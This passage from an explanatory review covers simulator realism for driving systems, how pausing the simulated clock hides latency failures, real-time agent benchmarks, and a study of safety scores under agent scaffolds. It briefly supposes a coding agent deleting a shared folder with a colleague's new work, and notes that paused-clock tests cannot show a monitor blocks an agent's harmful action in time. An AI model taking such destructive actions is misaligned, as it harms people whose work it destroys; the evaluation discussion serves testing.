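| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A simulator can raise *false alarms*, which are failures that do not happen in reality, or create *false confidence* by missing failures that do. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies. The model car's simulator did both with the same end-to-end program. On the hard course, the program failed every simulated run and no real one. In the unfamiliar room, it completed every simulated run but left the track in every real one, on average 37 percent of the way round.

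No single correction factor could fix both results. They also show how easily a tester could misapply the rule that a harness may replace a component if the replacement can only make failure more likely. A tester who had seen only the hard course might have concluded that the simulated camera images were harsher than real ones and therefore safe to use. In the other room, tests with the same kind of images missed a failure that happened every time.

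With the modular program, pure simulation reproduced none of the real failures on the hard course. The vehicle-in-the-loop setup produced two failures, but at a different obstacle and on a different stretch of track from the real ones, so they would have misled an engineer looking for the fault. Mixed reality produced two collisions and two lane departures, as the real runs did. The collisions happened at the same spot as in the real runs, but the lane departures differed slightly in time and place.

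The exact match between the two counts of four failures is partly luck, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. The contrast between simulation and reality is also uncertain for the modular program, because if both had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as four to none would occur about 8 percent of the time. The end-to-end program's results on the hard course are much harder to attribute to chance, since a split of five to none would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

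### Separating perception from actuation

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide the difference between simulation and reality into three gaps. The *actuation gap* is the difference in how the simulated and real cars respond to the same commands. The *perception gap*, a lack of observation fidelity, is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The *behaviour gap* is the resulting difference in how the program drives.

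To measure the actuation gap, the team replayed the same commands on the simulated and the physical car. On left turns, the real car followed a circle with an average radius of 1.79 metres, 0.81 metres larger than the simulated car's. On right turns the difference was only 0.16 metres, so the team suspects that the simulator's settings came from right turns. In straight runs of three seconds, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car travelled 0.87 metres further. The team also reports a lower average speed for the simulated car, which is hard to reconcile with the longer distance.

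Most of these errors almost disappeared in the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, where the same physical car was receiving the same commands. The result therefore mainly confirms that the motion-capture cameras tracked the car accurately and that the car behaved consistently. Braking was an exception. The real car stopped in 18 centimetres, and the error was about 2 centimetres in pure simulation but about 5 centimetres in the vehicle-in-the-loop setup.

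To measure the perception gap, the team compared camera images taken from matching positions. One of their twelve measures was structural similarity, which scores two identical images as 1. Fully simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The average error in the depth data was about 11 centimetres in simulation and about 4 in mixed reality. Mixed reality has an advantage in this comparison because most of each image comes from the real camera. Its virtual obstacles did not always line up with the real ones, especially towards the edges of the image. For a pair of obstacles 160 centimetres away, the real and virtual outlines overlapped by only 29 percent.

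The behaviour gap includes the car's path as well as its failures. The team measured the difference between two paths with the *Fréchet distance*, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back. For the end-to-end program on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in pure simulation, 3.55 with the vehicle in the loop and 0.30 in mixed reality. The large values probably exaggerate how differently the program steered, because the distance is also large when one run ends early and the other is complete.

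The team concluded from these numbers that perception mattered more than actuation. Replacing the simulated images with real ones prevented all five of the end-to-end program's failures on the hard course, while replacing the simulated car with the real one prevented none, even though the simulator's actuation errors were large.

To check the modular program more directly, the team ran a further experiment on the hard course, bypassing the perception module and giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The program then completed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality. The planner and controller could evidently handle the course, and the earlier failures in reality came from perception, which detected the obstacles too late. The simulated depth data was too clean to cause the same problem.

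This ranking may not hold for other vehicles. The model car moved at well under one metre per second in most of the actuation tests, so braking or steering errors put it off by only a few centimetres or tens of centimetres. A loaded truck on a wet motorway has much less room for such errors. Processing delay also could not affect the comparison, because both programs ran on the same workstation in every setup.

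### Whether modular and end-to-end systems are sensitive to different mismatches

In these experiments, the simulator underestimated the end-to-end program's performance on the hard course and overestimated the modular program's. The end-to-end program failed in the new room, but the change of room didn't affect the modular program. It may be too hasty to conclude from this that end-to-end systems are sensitive to how a scene looks and modular systems to measurement noise.

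The data do not support that conclusion, because the two programs also used different sensors. The end-to-end program relied on the camera, while the modular program relied on the depth sensor, which does not register the colour of a floor. A modular program with a camera might also have driven poorly in the new room. Researchers would have to run both kinds of program on the same sensor data to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the sensor.

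In the physical runs, the modular program also received its exact position from the motion-capture system, which a car on the road would not have. The experiments therefore did not test failures that begin when a car misjudges its own position. Other researchers have rarely studied these failures either. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only seven studies on simulating how a car estimates its position.

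The wider literature is not yet enough to settle the question. The survey includes 29 studies of complete modular systems and eight of end-to-end systems, with two studies counted in both groups. The groups tend to use different evaluation methods.

Testers can find the cause of a failure more easily in a modular system, because they can replace one module's output with correct values, as the team did with the obstacle positions. The end-to-end network has no separate perception output to replace. But a test that always gives the planner perfect obstacle positions can be misleading, because the planner may pass every time and engineers will learn nothing about what it does when perception is late or wrong.

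### Simulated lidar and the driving system's response

Two years before the model-car experiments, researchers at Waabi studied which details of simulated sensor data change a driving system's decisions. Waabi develops self-driving trucks and tests them in its own simulator. The study, *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023), examined lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and measures distances from the time they take to return.

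The team recorded real traffic on a Californian highway and rebuilt each scene in a simulator, with the same road and the same vehicles in the same places. They ran Waabi's driving system on the real lidar data and again on the simulated data, then compared what it did at three stages:

1. They checked whether it detected the same vehicles. Perfect agreement scores 1.
2. They compared its predictions of where those vehicles would go.
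3. They compared the paths it planned for its own vehicle over the next five seconds. Identical plans score 0.

With the basic simulator, detection agreement was 0.77 and the difference between the plans was 3.22. The researchers then switched sensor effects on and off, or copied them from the real recordings into the simulated data.

*Motion blur* mattered most among the scanning effects. A spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, during which a car at highway speed travels about three metres, so the car's shape in the data is stretched or squashed and its position may shift slightly. Many simulators keep every vehicle still during the scan. When the team did the same, detection agreement fell to 0.49.

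*Multiple echoes* occur when one pulse strikes two surfaces, such as the edge of a truck and the road behind it, and returns twice. These extra points made up about 5 percent of the data, but adding them reduced the difference between the plans to 2.71. In one scene, leaving them out made the system miss an object and plan an unsafe path.

*Unreturned pulses* are those that never come back, for example because they strike a shiny car at a shallow angle. Removing only the corresponding points from the simulated data made agreement slightly worse. When the team also corrected the distances of the remaining points, the difference between the plans fell to 0.92, the best result short of copying everything, compared with 1.80 from correcting the distances alone. A developer who tried one improvement at a time could easily have discarded the removal of these points, one of the most useful changes.

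Simulating the distortion caused by the lidar's own movement made little difference, probably because the driving system already corrected for it, which another company's system might not do. The effect of a flaw in sensor data depends on the software that receives it, so the researchers judged realism by the driving system's response. A measure of appearance would count a misplaced point on a distant hedge the same as one on the car in front, although only the error on the car is likely to make the vehicle brake.

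Comparing average accuracy is not enough either. A system might detect 90 of 100 cars in both the real and the simulated data but miss a different ten in each, and one of those may be directly ahead. Manivasagam and colleagues found that the simulation with the closer accuracy score produced detections and plans that agreed less well with those from the real data. Even agreement on individual detections can mislead. When they mixed purchased 3D models of vehicles with shapes reconstructed from lidar, agreement on detections fell but agreement between the plans improved. They suspect that the mixture more accurately represented the few vehicles that mattered to the plan.

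Waabi had an obvious interest in the subject, and the researchers used its own driving system and recordings. Still, they published results unflattering to common simulators, including the type they had built. The recordings were twenty clips of twenty seconds each, less than seven minutes of driving on one highway. The test was also open-loop, so that the surrounding traffic would behave identically in both versions. It therefore could not show whether a small difference in one plan would grow into a crash.

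Waabi has since made the stronger claim that its simulator is 99.7 percent realistic, according to the University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*. The metric is Waabi's own and measures how closely its vehicle's path in simulation matches the path in the same real scenario. Comparing paths is a sensible way to test a simulator, but a high average could hide the rare scenario in which the simulated truck stops and the real one does not.

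### Newer simulators and a full-size car

Other developers now test simulators in a similar way. *SaLF* (2025) compares detections, predictions and plans on 187 highway sequences. *RealEngine* (2025) measures how much a planner's score changes when simulated data replaces the real data from the camera, the lidar or both. It concludes that the planned paths in simulation stayed close to the real ones.

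*DecoupleGS* (2026), from a rival team, rates RealEngine less favourably. It compares four simulators by giving their images to UniAD, an end-to-end driving system. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres with real images, 0.82 metres with DecoupleGS's images and 1.15 metres with RealEngine's, the worst result of the four. Both teams judged realism by the planner's response, and each team's results favoured its own simulator, so an independent comparison is still needed even with a good type of measure.

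*FlowSim* (2026) takes the idea further by simulating the internal numbers that a neural network computes from each camera image before deciding how to drive, instead of the image itself. This avoids unrealistic images, but the part of the network that interprets images no longer runs in the test. An engineer could not use FlowSim to find a failure like the one in the unfamiliar room if the fault lay in that part.

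*Sim-to-Real Autonomous Driving Testing via Scene Reconstruction and Neural Rendering*, a master's thesis by Jannussi, is the closest check of the model-car results on a full-size vehicle. An end-to-end program used camera images to steer a Volkswagen Passat along a public road lined with parked cars, while a human controlled the speed. Jannussi rebuilt the road in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tried three techniques for making the simulator's images more realistic. Two, Gaussian splatting and neural radiance fields, reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from real photographs. The third used Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

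The table shows how many of three runs the program completed. For snow, where the program never finished, the table also gives the average share of the route it covered.

| Images given to the program | Sun | Cloud | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 3 | 3 | 0 (47%) |
| Gaussian splatting | 3 | 3 | 0 (70%) |
| Neural radiance fields | 0 | 3 | 0 (58%) |
| Stable Diffusion | 0 | 2 | 0 (16%) |
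| Unmodified simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 (25%) |

As with the model car on the hard course, unmodified simulation produced false alarms, and more realistic images removed many of them. The thesis also supports judging images by how well the program drives with them. In sunshine, images from neural radiance fields scored slightly higher on structural similarity than those from Gaussian splatting, yet the program failed every run with the former and none with the latter. In snow, the program did worse with Stable Diffusion's images than with the simulator's plain ones. But Jannussi found that the overall ranking by image quality broadly matched the ranking by driving, so image measures may still help developers discard poor candidates.

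In snow, even the best technique, Gaussian splatting, would give a tester false confidence, because every run with it got about as far as the best real run or slightly further. One run ended because the technique could not draw the view from a position that the original recordings did not cover. Any simulator that reconstructs a recorded drive has this weakness to some extent. Its images become less reliable as the program strays from the recorded route, and safety tests often need to examine those departures.

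The thesis is not fully independent confirmation, because Andrea Stocco, who co-wrote the model-car study, helped supervise it. *Cam2Sim* (2026) uses the same Passat and a similar driving program. The thesis also covers only one route, with no moving traffic, and the simulated car drove at a steady 10 kilometres per hour.

### From a model car to the road

The model-car study is even narrower. Its main comparison rests on 29 real runs on two indoor tracks, with stationary obstacles and no other traffic or weather. The car lacks the suspension and weight distribution of a full-size vehicle. The simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, which may have enlarged the perception gap. The team expects similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, but to a different degree. The Passat results support this for one camera-based program, but nobody has repeated the whole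 four-way comparison on a road vehicle. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only one study that examined whether a small vehicle can substitute for a full-size one.

Waabi already uses mixed reality on its trucks. According to Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, the truck's own computer adds virtual road users to the sensor data within a few milliseconds as the truck drives. This suggests that the method is practical at full scale. To find out whether it predicts real failures at that scale, engineers would need to repeat some of the scenarios with physical obstacles, such as foam cars on a closed track, and report how often the results disagreed. The survey recommends publishing disagreements in both directions, with separate figures for routine scenarios and for those the system barely passes or barely fails.

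## Simulators that stop the clock while the system computes

The model-car experiments kept processing delay the same in every setup, but many driving simulators remove it altogether by stopping the simulated clock while the driving program computes. A program that takes ten seconds to choose a steering angle then does as well as one that takes a hundredth of a second. Pausing the clock can hide failures caused by slow computation, even if the clock is otherwise accurate.

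### Synchronous and asynchronous simulation

In a *synchronous* simulation, the simulator sends the driving program a set of images and pauses the simulated world until the program returns its commands. The simulator then advances the world by a fixed step, often 0.05 seconds, and sends the next images. In an *asynchronous* simulation, the world, including other cars, keeps moving while the program computes, and the program's last command usually stays in effect until a new one arrives.

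The CARLA simulator starts in asynchronous mode, but *Synchrony and time-step*, part of its documentation, recommends switching to synchronous mode to run a driving agent or collect training data. It gives several reasons. If a slow program cannot keep up with an asynchronous world, sensor data pile up and get lost or mixed. A program with many sensors cannot tell whether their data come from the same moment. Asynchronous runs are also hard to repeat, because their timing depends on how fast the computer is working. Synchronous mode avoids these problems and lets a laboratory with modest computers test a large model.

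Asynchronous mode can also make timing unrealistic. With fixed time steps, CARLA runs an asynchronous world as fast as the computer allows. If the computer simulates one second of traffic in half a second, 0.6 simulated seconds pass while a program takes 0.3 seconds to respond. For a valid test, the simulated world has to advance by the time the deployed system would have taken to respond, and a simulator can do this in either mode.

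### A car that stops in time only in the simulator

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) when an obstacle appears 18 metres ahead. The car brakes at 7 m/s². Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, 225/14, or about 16.1 metres. If the simulator stops the clock while the system computes, the car brakes as soon as the obstacle appears and halts 1.9 metres short of it.

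Now suppose the driving program needs 0.3 seconds to process the image and send the command. The car travels 4.5 metres at full speed before it brakes, which leaves 13.5 metres for braking. Over that distance, the square of its speed falls by 2 × 7 × 13.5 = 189, from 225 to 36, so the car hits the obstacle at 6 metres per second.

The 1.9 spare metres allow for a delay of about 0.13 seconds. Some current driving programs take much longer. *AutoMoT* (2026) compares the computing times of several programs built on vision-language models, which process images and text. The last column shows how each delay would affect the car in the example.

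| Program | Computing time | Outcome in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT, reusing earlier reasoning | 0.037 s | Stops 1.4 m short |
| AutoMoT, reasoning afresh each time | 0.117 s | Stops 0.2 m short |
| SimLingo | 0.43 s | Hits at 8 m/s |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.07 s | Hits at 14 m/s |
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 s | Hits at 15 m/s, before braking |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | Hits at 15 m/s, before braking |

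In a synchronous simulation, each of these programs would stop the car 1.9 metres short of the obstacle if it recognised the obstacle and braked. Faster hardware would shorten the delays, but the example leaves out delays in the camera and brakes. It also assumes that the program starts on a new image just as the obstacle appears. If a program that needs 0.3 seconds per image has just started on the previous one, it has to finish that first. The total delay is then almost 0.6 seconds, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 10 metres per second.

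### Streaming perception

In 2020, most tests of object detectors ignored this problem. A detector is a program that draws boxes around the cars, people and other objects in an image. In the usual *offline* test, researchers give it one video frame, wait for it to finish, and compare its boxes with the objects in that frame. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a test that counts the delay:

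1. The video plays at its normal speed of 30 frames per second, and the detector can use only the frames that have already arrived.
2. When the detector finishes a frame, it stores its boxes as its latest output.
3. Each time a new frame arrives, the benchmark reads the latest output, however old it is.
4. The benchmark compares those boxes with where the objects are now, which may differ from where they were in the frame that the detector analysed.

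The benchmark compares the true positions *y*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ with the last output the detector completed before *t*ᵢ. Researchers can apply any accuracy measure to these pairs. Li and colleagues used average precision, which scores a detector from 0 to 100 on how well it finds objects and how accurately it places the boxes.

The most accurate detector, Hybrid Task Cascade, scored 38.0 offline. Its streaming score was only 6.2 because it needed 700 milliseconds per frame, and about 21 new frames arrived while it worked on one. RetinaNet could finish each frame before the next arrived when the images were shrunk to a fifth of their width and height, but it then missed so many objects that its streaming score was only 6.0. The best choice was Mask R-CNN at half scale, which took 57 milliseconds per frame and scored 12.0, even though it was too slow to process every frame and was less accurate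 offline than Hybrid Task Cascade.

The best detector also depended on the rest of the system. When the team added software that forecasts where objects will move, running Mask R-CNN at three-quarter scale became worthwhile, even though it took 93 milliseconds. The complete system scored 17.8, which rose only to 20.3 when the team simulated an unlimited number of graphics processors. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) later trained fast detectors to predict the boxes for the next frame, so that the boxes would be correct by the time they were ready.

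Li and colleagues acknowledged that the results depend on the hardware and compared their method to hardware-in-the-loop testing. Their benchmark also lets users set each component's computing time, so a car maker could enter the times measured on the car's own computer. But the test is open-loop, so it cannot show whether a late detection would cause a crash.

### Driving benchmarks that count delay

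Closed-loop benchmarks can show that, but many stop the clock while the system computes. Bench2Drive tests driving programs on 220 short routes in CARLA that include situations such as merging and emergency braking. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* that it cannot realistically model delay because it runs synchronously.

They kept the synchronous simulator because the asynchronous mode risked losing data or crashing, but they added a delay to account for each program's computing time. The simulator still waits for the program, while a timer measures how long it takes. The car then keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake settings for the corresponding number of steps, rounded down. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a computation of 0.13 seconds delays the new settings by two steps, so the method slightly understates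 the delay.

The effect varied greatly between programs. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route that a program completes, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. When the team counted delay, the score of a program called VAD fell from 42.35 to 31.92. The score of TCP, a lighter program, hardly changed and stood at 42.63. TCP was therefore clearly better when the clock ran, although the two had scored about the same with it stopped. Ji and colleagues suggest that VAD lost more points because it drives faster.

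A third program, UniAD, averaged about 2.3 decisions per second and scored 30.69. At a steady two decisions per second, it scored 33.50. Neighbouring speeds often differ by a point or two in these tests, so this gap alone is weak evidence that uneven delays do extra harm. But the team also found that UniAD is slowest when something is in its way, which is a reason to expect such harm. Its collision-avoidance routine takes more than 150 milliseconds and runs only when another module detects a possible collision. Removing the module that triggers the routine raised the score by 17 percent. A simulation that added only UniAD's average delay would underestimate its delay in an emergency and overestimate it on an empty road.

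In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report their driving system's computing time alongside its Bench2Drive score of 80.30. The system is meant to make a decision every 0.1 seconds but needs about 0.11, so its commands arrive slightly late. To measure the effect of such a lag, the team also ran the benchmark with delayed commands. The system is also designed to handle a longer delay. A large model on a second processor takes almost a second to update its representation of the surroundings, so the part that drives the car combines a representation that is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old with current camera images.

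A real car keeps moving while the system computes. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, at no more than 3.5 metres per second, while a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds to choose a command. The car usually travelled about 4 metres between the model's latest camera image and the arrival of its command.

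Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 typically took 22.2 seconds to work out the next move. Each command expired after a set time and the car then braked, so the car often stood still while Fable computed. This was close to a synchronous simulation in the real world, but stopping slowed the steering, which took about 4 seconds to respond fully when the car started from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when it was already rolling.

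Astra was the only model to finish the course, on its second attempt. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of the cones to drive on. They would probably have made the same mistake with the clock stopped, so delay does not explain most of the failures. With only one series of attempts per model, the results are weak evidence of which model drives best.

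An early version of the team's harness handled delay badly. The models had to draw a path from the latest image, and in one run the car moved 2.4 metres while a model was planning. The harness then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer near the start of the path. In the final version, every response from the car includes the time and the age of the image, so a model can allow for the delay.

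### Agents in environments that keep running

Most tests of language-model agents are synchronous too. A coding agent can spend ten minutes choosing its next command and find its sandbox unchanged. Meta's *ARE* (2025) introduced a platform where time keeps passing during a test, and a benchmark called Gaia2. Gaia2 gives an agent a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Messages arrive and other events occur while the agent works. In one task, the agent has to ask some colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

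*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) pauses its simulation while the model generates a response, then moves the simulation's clock forward by the time the response took. This keeps server outages and usage limits from distorting the results. The method is sensible for comparing models, but a company whose customers would experience those outages needs to count them.

One group of tasks, called Time, depends on acting at the right moment. The team ran these tasks normally and in an "instant" mode, in which responses took no simulated time:

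| Model | Thinking time counted | Thinking time not counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |

On the Time tasks, GPT-5 did better than Sonnet in instant mode but worse when its thinking time counted. More reasoning lowered GPT-5's success rate on these tasks from 5.2 percent with minimal effort to 2.3 percent with low effort and zero with high effort, while its average across all task groups rose from 18.2 to 34.6 and then 42.1 percent. GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the Time tasks in instant mode, so speed was not the only obstacle. Some of these tasks require several actions at almost the same moment, and the test's scaffold could carry out only one at a time.

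Newer models have the same problem. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) presents 100 small games that an agent plays by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. In one, the agent has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra passed 9 percent of the games at normal speed, 57 percent when the games ran 64 times slower, and 75 percent when they paused for each decision. Because the games were otherwise the same, these differences must come mainly from speed.

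When the researchers also let Astra write and run code, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 percent. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found each moving key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold around this idea in *AutoPILOT*. The model writes a short program that plays the game for up to two minutes and returns control when the situation changes. They compared AutoPILOT with VISTA, which calls the model before every action, on 120 browser games. Both scaffolds used GPT-6.1 Sol, which typically took 6.1 seconds per call.

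| Scaffold | Games paused during calls | Games kept running |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 56.1% | 38.3% |
| AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% |

VISTA's success rate fell most, from 56.7 to 16.7 percent, in the 40 games where a player who does nothing soon loses, such as shooting games. In the other 80 games, it fell only from about 56 to 49 percent. How much a delay hurts performance therefore depends on what happens in the environment during the delay, as well as on its length.

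An agent can also make the right choice too late. In one experiment in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026), agents that operate a computer screen often missed the deadline in the tests with the tightest time limits, though they never chose a wrong action. Prompting an agent to think ahead did not help, because it then wrote a longer answer, which took more time.

### Measuring time in seconds or in tokens

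If a test measures time in seconds, its result depends on the computers that run the model and how busy they are. Some researchers avoid this by counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses games that move forward one step each time the model has produced a fixed number of tokens. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction. An agent that made long plans scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 when it had 4,000.

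*Realtime-Bench* (2026) also uses a token clock, because actual seconds would tie the result to the speed of a particular deployment. That dependence is a nuisance when comparing agents in general, but it is part of what testers need to measure to support a safety claim about one product. A model that writes 8,000 tokens before acting takes 80 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 160 seconds at 50, yet a token clock treats the two as equal. It also leaves out network delays and tool response times.

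The clock matters in training as well. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake with the clock stopped. When they tested it in games that advanced every 50 tokens, the model lost at least 97 percent of the reward it had earned at a slower pace. It scored 0.02 in Snake, while another copy, trained in games that kept running while it thought and gradually sped up, scored 0.85. The model was therefore fast enough to play, but training with the clock stopped had given the first copy no reason to learn when to stop thinking.

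### Claims that survive a stopped clock

A stopped clock does no harm if the surroundings stay the same while the system computes, or change too slowly to affect the result. Otherwise, it depends on the claim:

| Claim | Does a test with a stopped clock support it? |
|---|---|
| The system chooses the right action for a given input | Yes, if it would have the same time to compute in use |
| An agent can repair a program that nobody else is editing | Yes, unless there is a deadline |
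| A car will stop before it hits an obstacle | No, unless the testers add the delay |
| One system is safer than another in moving traffic | No, because the order can change |
| A monitor will block an agent's harmful action in time | No, if the agent waits for the monitor only in the test |
| An agent lacks the ability to do something dangerous | Often, because the agent has more time than it would in use |

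Stopping the clock makes a test stricter mainly when the test is meant to support the last claim. Astra's 9 percent pass rate at normal speed would be poor evidence that it lacks the skills for the other games, since it passed 75 percent when they paused. Someone who wanted to misuse an agent might also find a way around its slowness, for example by letting it write code. Failure is much better evidence that an agent lacks an ability if the simulator pauses while the agent computes and the agent has every tool a user could give it.

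Whether stopping the clock can hide a fault in the coding agent depends on who else uses its files. Suppose the agent lists the contents of a shared folder, thinks for 20 seconds and then deletes the whole folder because everything in it looked out of date. If a colleague saved new work there during those 20 seconds, the agent deletes that too. In a sandbox that only the agent can change, the same decision is harmless because no new work can appear while it thinks. Running the clock would not expose the fault unless the testers also simulated the colleague.

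Testers can support a claim about a moving world with a synchronous simulator if they add the system's delay to the simulation, as Ji and colleagues did. They should measure the delay on the deployed hardware, from the moment a sensor records the scene to the moment the brakes or tools respond. For the car in the braking example, they would need to know how often the delay exceeds 0.13 seconds when there is an obstacle ahead, which an average doesn't show.

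## The same language model tested alone and inside an agent scaffold

Many published safety scores for language models come from tests in which the model receives one question and gives one answer. Products often put the same model inside a scaffold, which may call it several times or split a request into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether a scaffold changes the scores by giving six models the same questions with and without one.

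### Four ways to ask a question

The models, in their versions of February 2026, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Each question asks about people in a short passage, and in about half the cases the right answer is that the passage doesn't say.
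- TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy benchmark (500) asks for an opinion after a user has revealed theirs. An answer counts as safe if the model does not just take the user's side.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) mix harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound harmful.

The first three are multiple-choice. For the fourth, another language model judges the responses. Each model answered in four setups:

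- *Direct call.* The model receives the instructions and the question and answers once.
- *ReAct.* The model writes down a thought, may call a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text.
- *Multi-agent.* The model drafts an answer. A second copy of it, with instructions to act as a critic, checks the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy may then revise its answer once.
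- *Map-reduce.* The model breaks the question into sub-questions. Further copies, called workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original. A last call, the reducer, receives the original question and the workers' answers, and chooses the final answer.

Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The sycophancy questions in the original plan turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras used them as a control and later added new sycophancy questions. The analysis included 60,112 of the 62,808 runs. Most of the excluded runs were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

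A scaffold with no statistically significant effect may still do harm that a study is too small to detect. Gringras therefore set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance. A scaffold counted as equivalent to a direct call only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for its effect lay within that margin.

### What the averages show

| Setup | Safe answers | Change from direct call, in points (95% confidence interval) |
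|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce produced one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks because only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with detailed records include a tool call. In the others, the model answered in a single model call, much as it did without the scaffold. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents that search the web or edit files.

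The multi-agent average conceals effects that cancel out. This table gives the change from a direct call in points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve effects meet the standard for equivalence. The averages also depend on how many questions each benchmark contributes. If all four benchmarks counted equally, the loss under map-reduce would be about 5 points instead of 7.

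The multi-agent scaffold lost accuracy on BBQ only on questions that the passage answers, where accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. Accuracy rose slightly on the other questions. A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic made the models too cautious. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Mild wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, while forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. When the passage contained the answer, models also replied that they could not tell 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent in a direct call. Two companies could both put a critic in their scaffold and get quite different results because they worded one prompt differently.

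### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Suppose a BBQ-style question describes a nurse and a builder at a bus stop and asks which one is bad at maths. The options are the nurse, the builder and "not enough information".

1. The first call receives the whole question, including the options.
2. It writes sub-questions such as "What does the passage tell us about each person?" and "Which of them is bad at maths?"
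3. A worker receives the second sub-question without the options. Nothing reminds it that "not enough information" is an acceptable answer, so it may name the nurse.
4. The reducer can see the options again, but it also has a worker's confident answer, and it chooses the nurse.

Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see which calls received the options. Signs of the options, such as letters in brackets, appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first call. Each run had up to three workers, and these signs appeared in none of the first workers' inputs, three of the second workers' and five of the third workers'.

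Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and tested five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

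For the five models combined, restoring the options recovered about 60 percent of the loss, though it did not help Llama. The note also changed the workers' instructions, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much of the loss was due to the missing options. Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused the loss. On a similar set of questions, models that reasoned at length in a single call, with the options visible, scored between 0.4 points lower and 5.5 points higher than without the extra reasoning. Map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points.

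A scaffold's name is a poor guide to its effect. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has a map-reduce chain whose workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that chain and 28 with Gringras's own version of map-reduce.

People rarely send an agent multiple-choice questions, so some of the 7.3 points would not carry over to a real product. But the same step could drop more important information. A user might ask an agent to summarise a contract for a supplier without revealing the price. If the sub-question omits that condition, the worker that writes the summary will not receive it. In the traced runs, key words from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, reached every worker, while the options in the user's message mostly did not. Developers can check this in their own scaffold by logging the input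 to every call, which is much cheaper than running a whole benchmark.

### Question format and scoring

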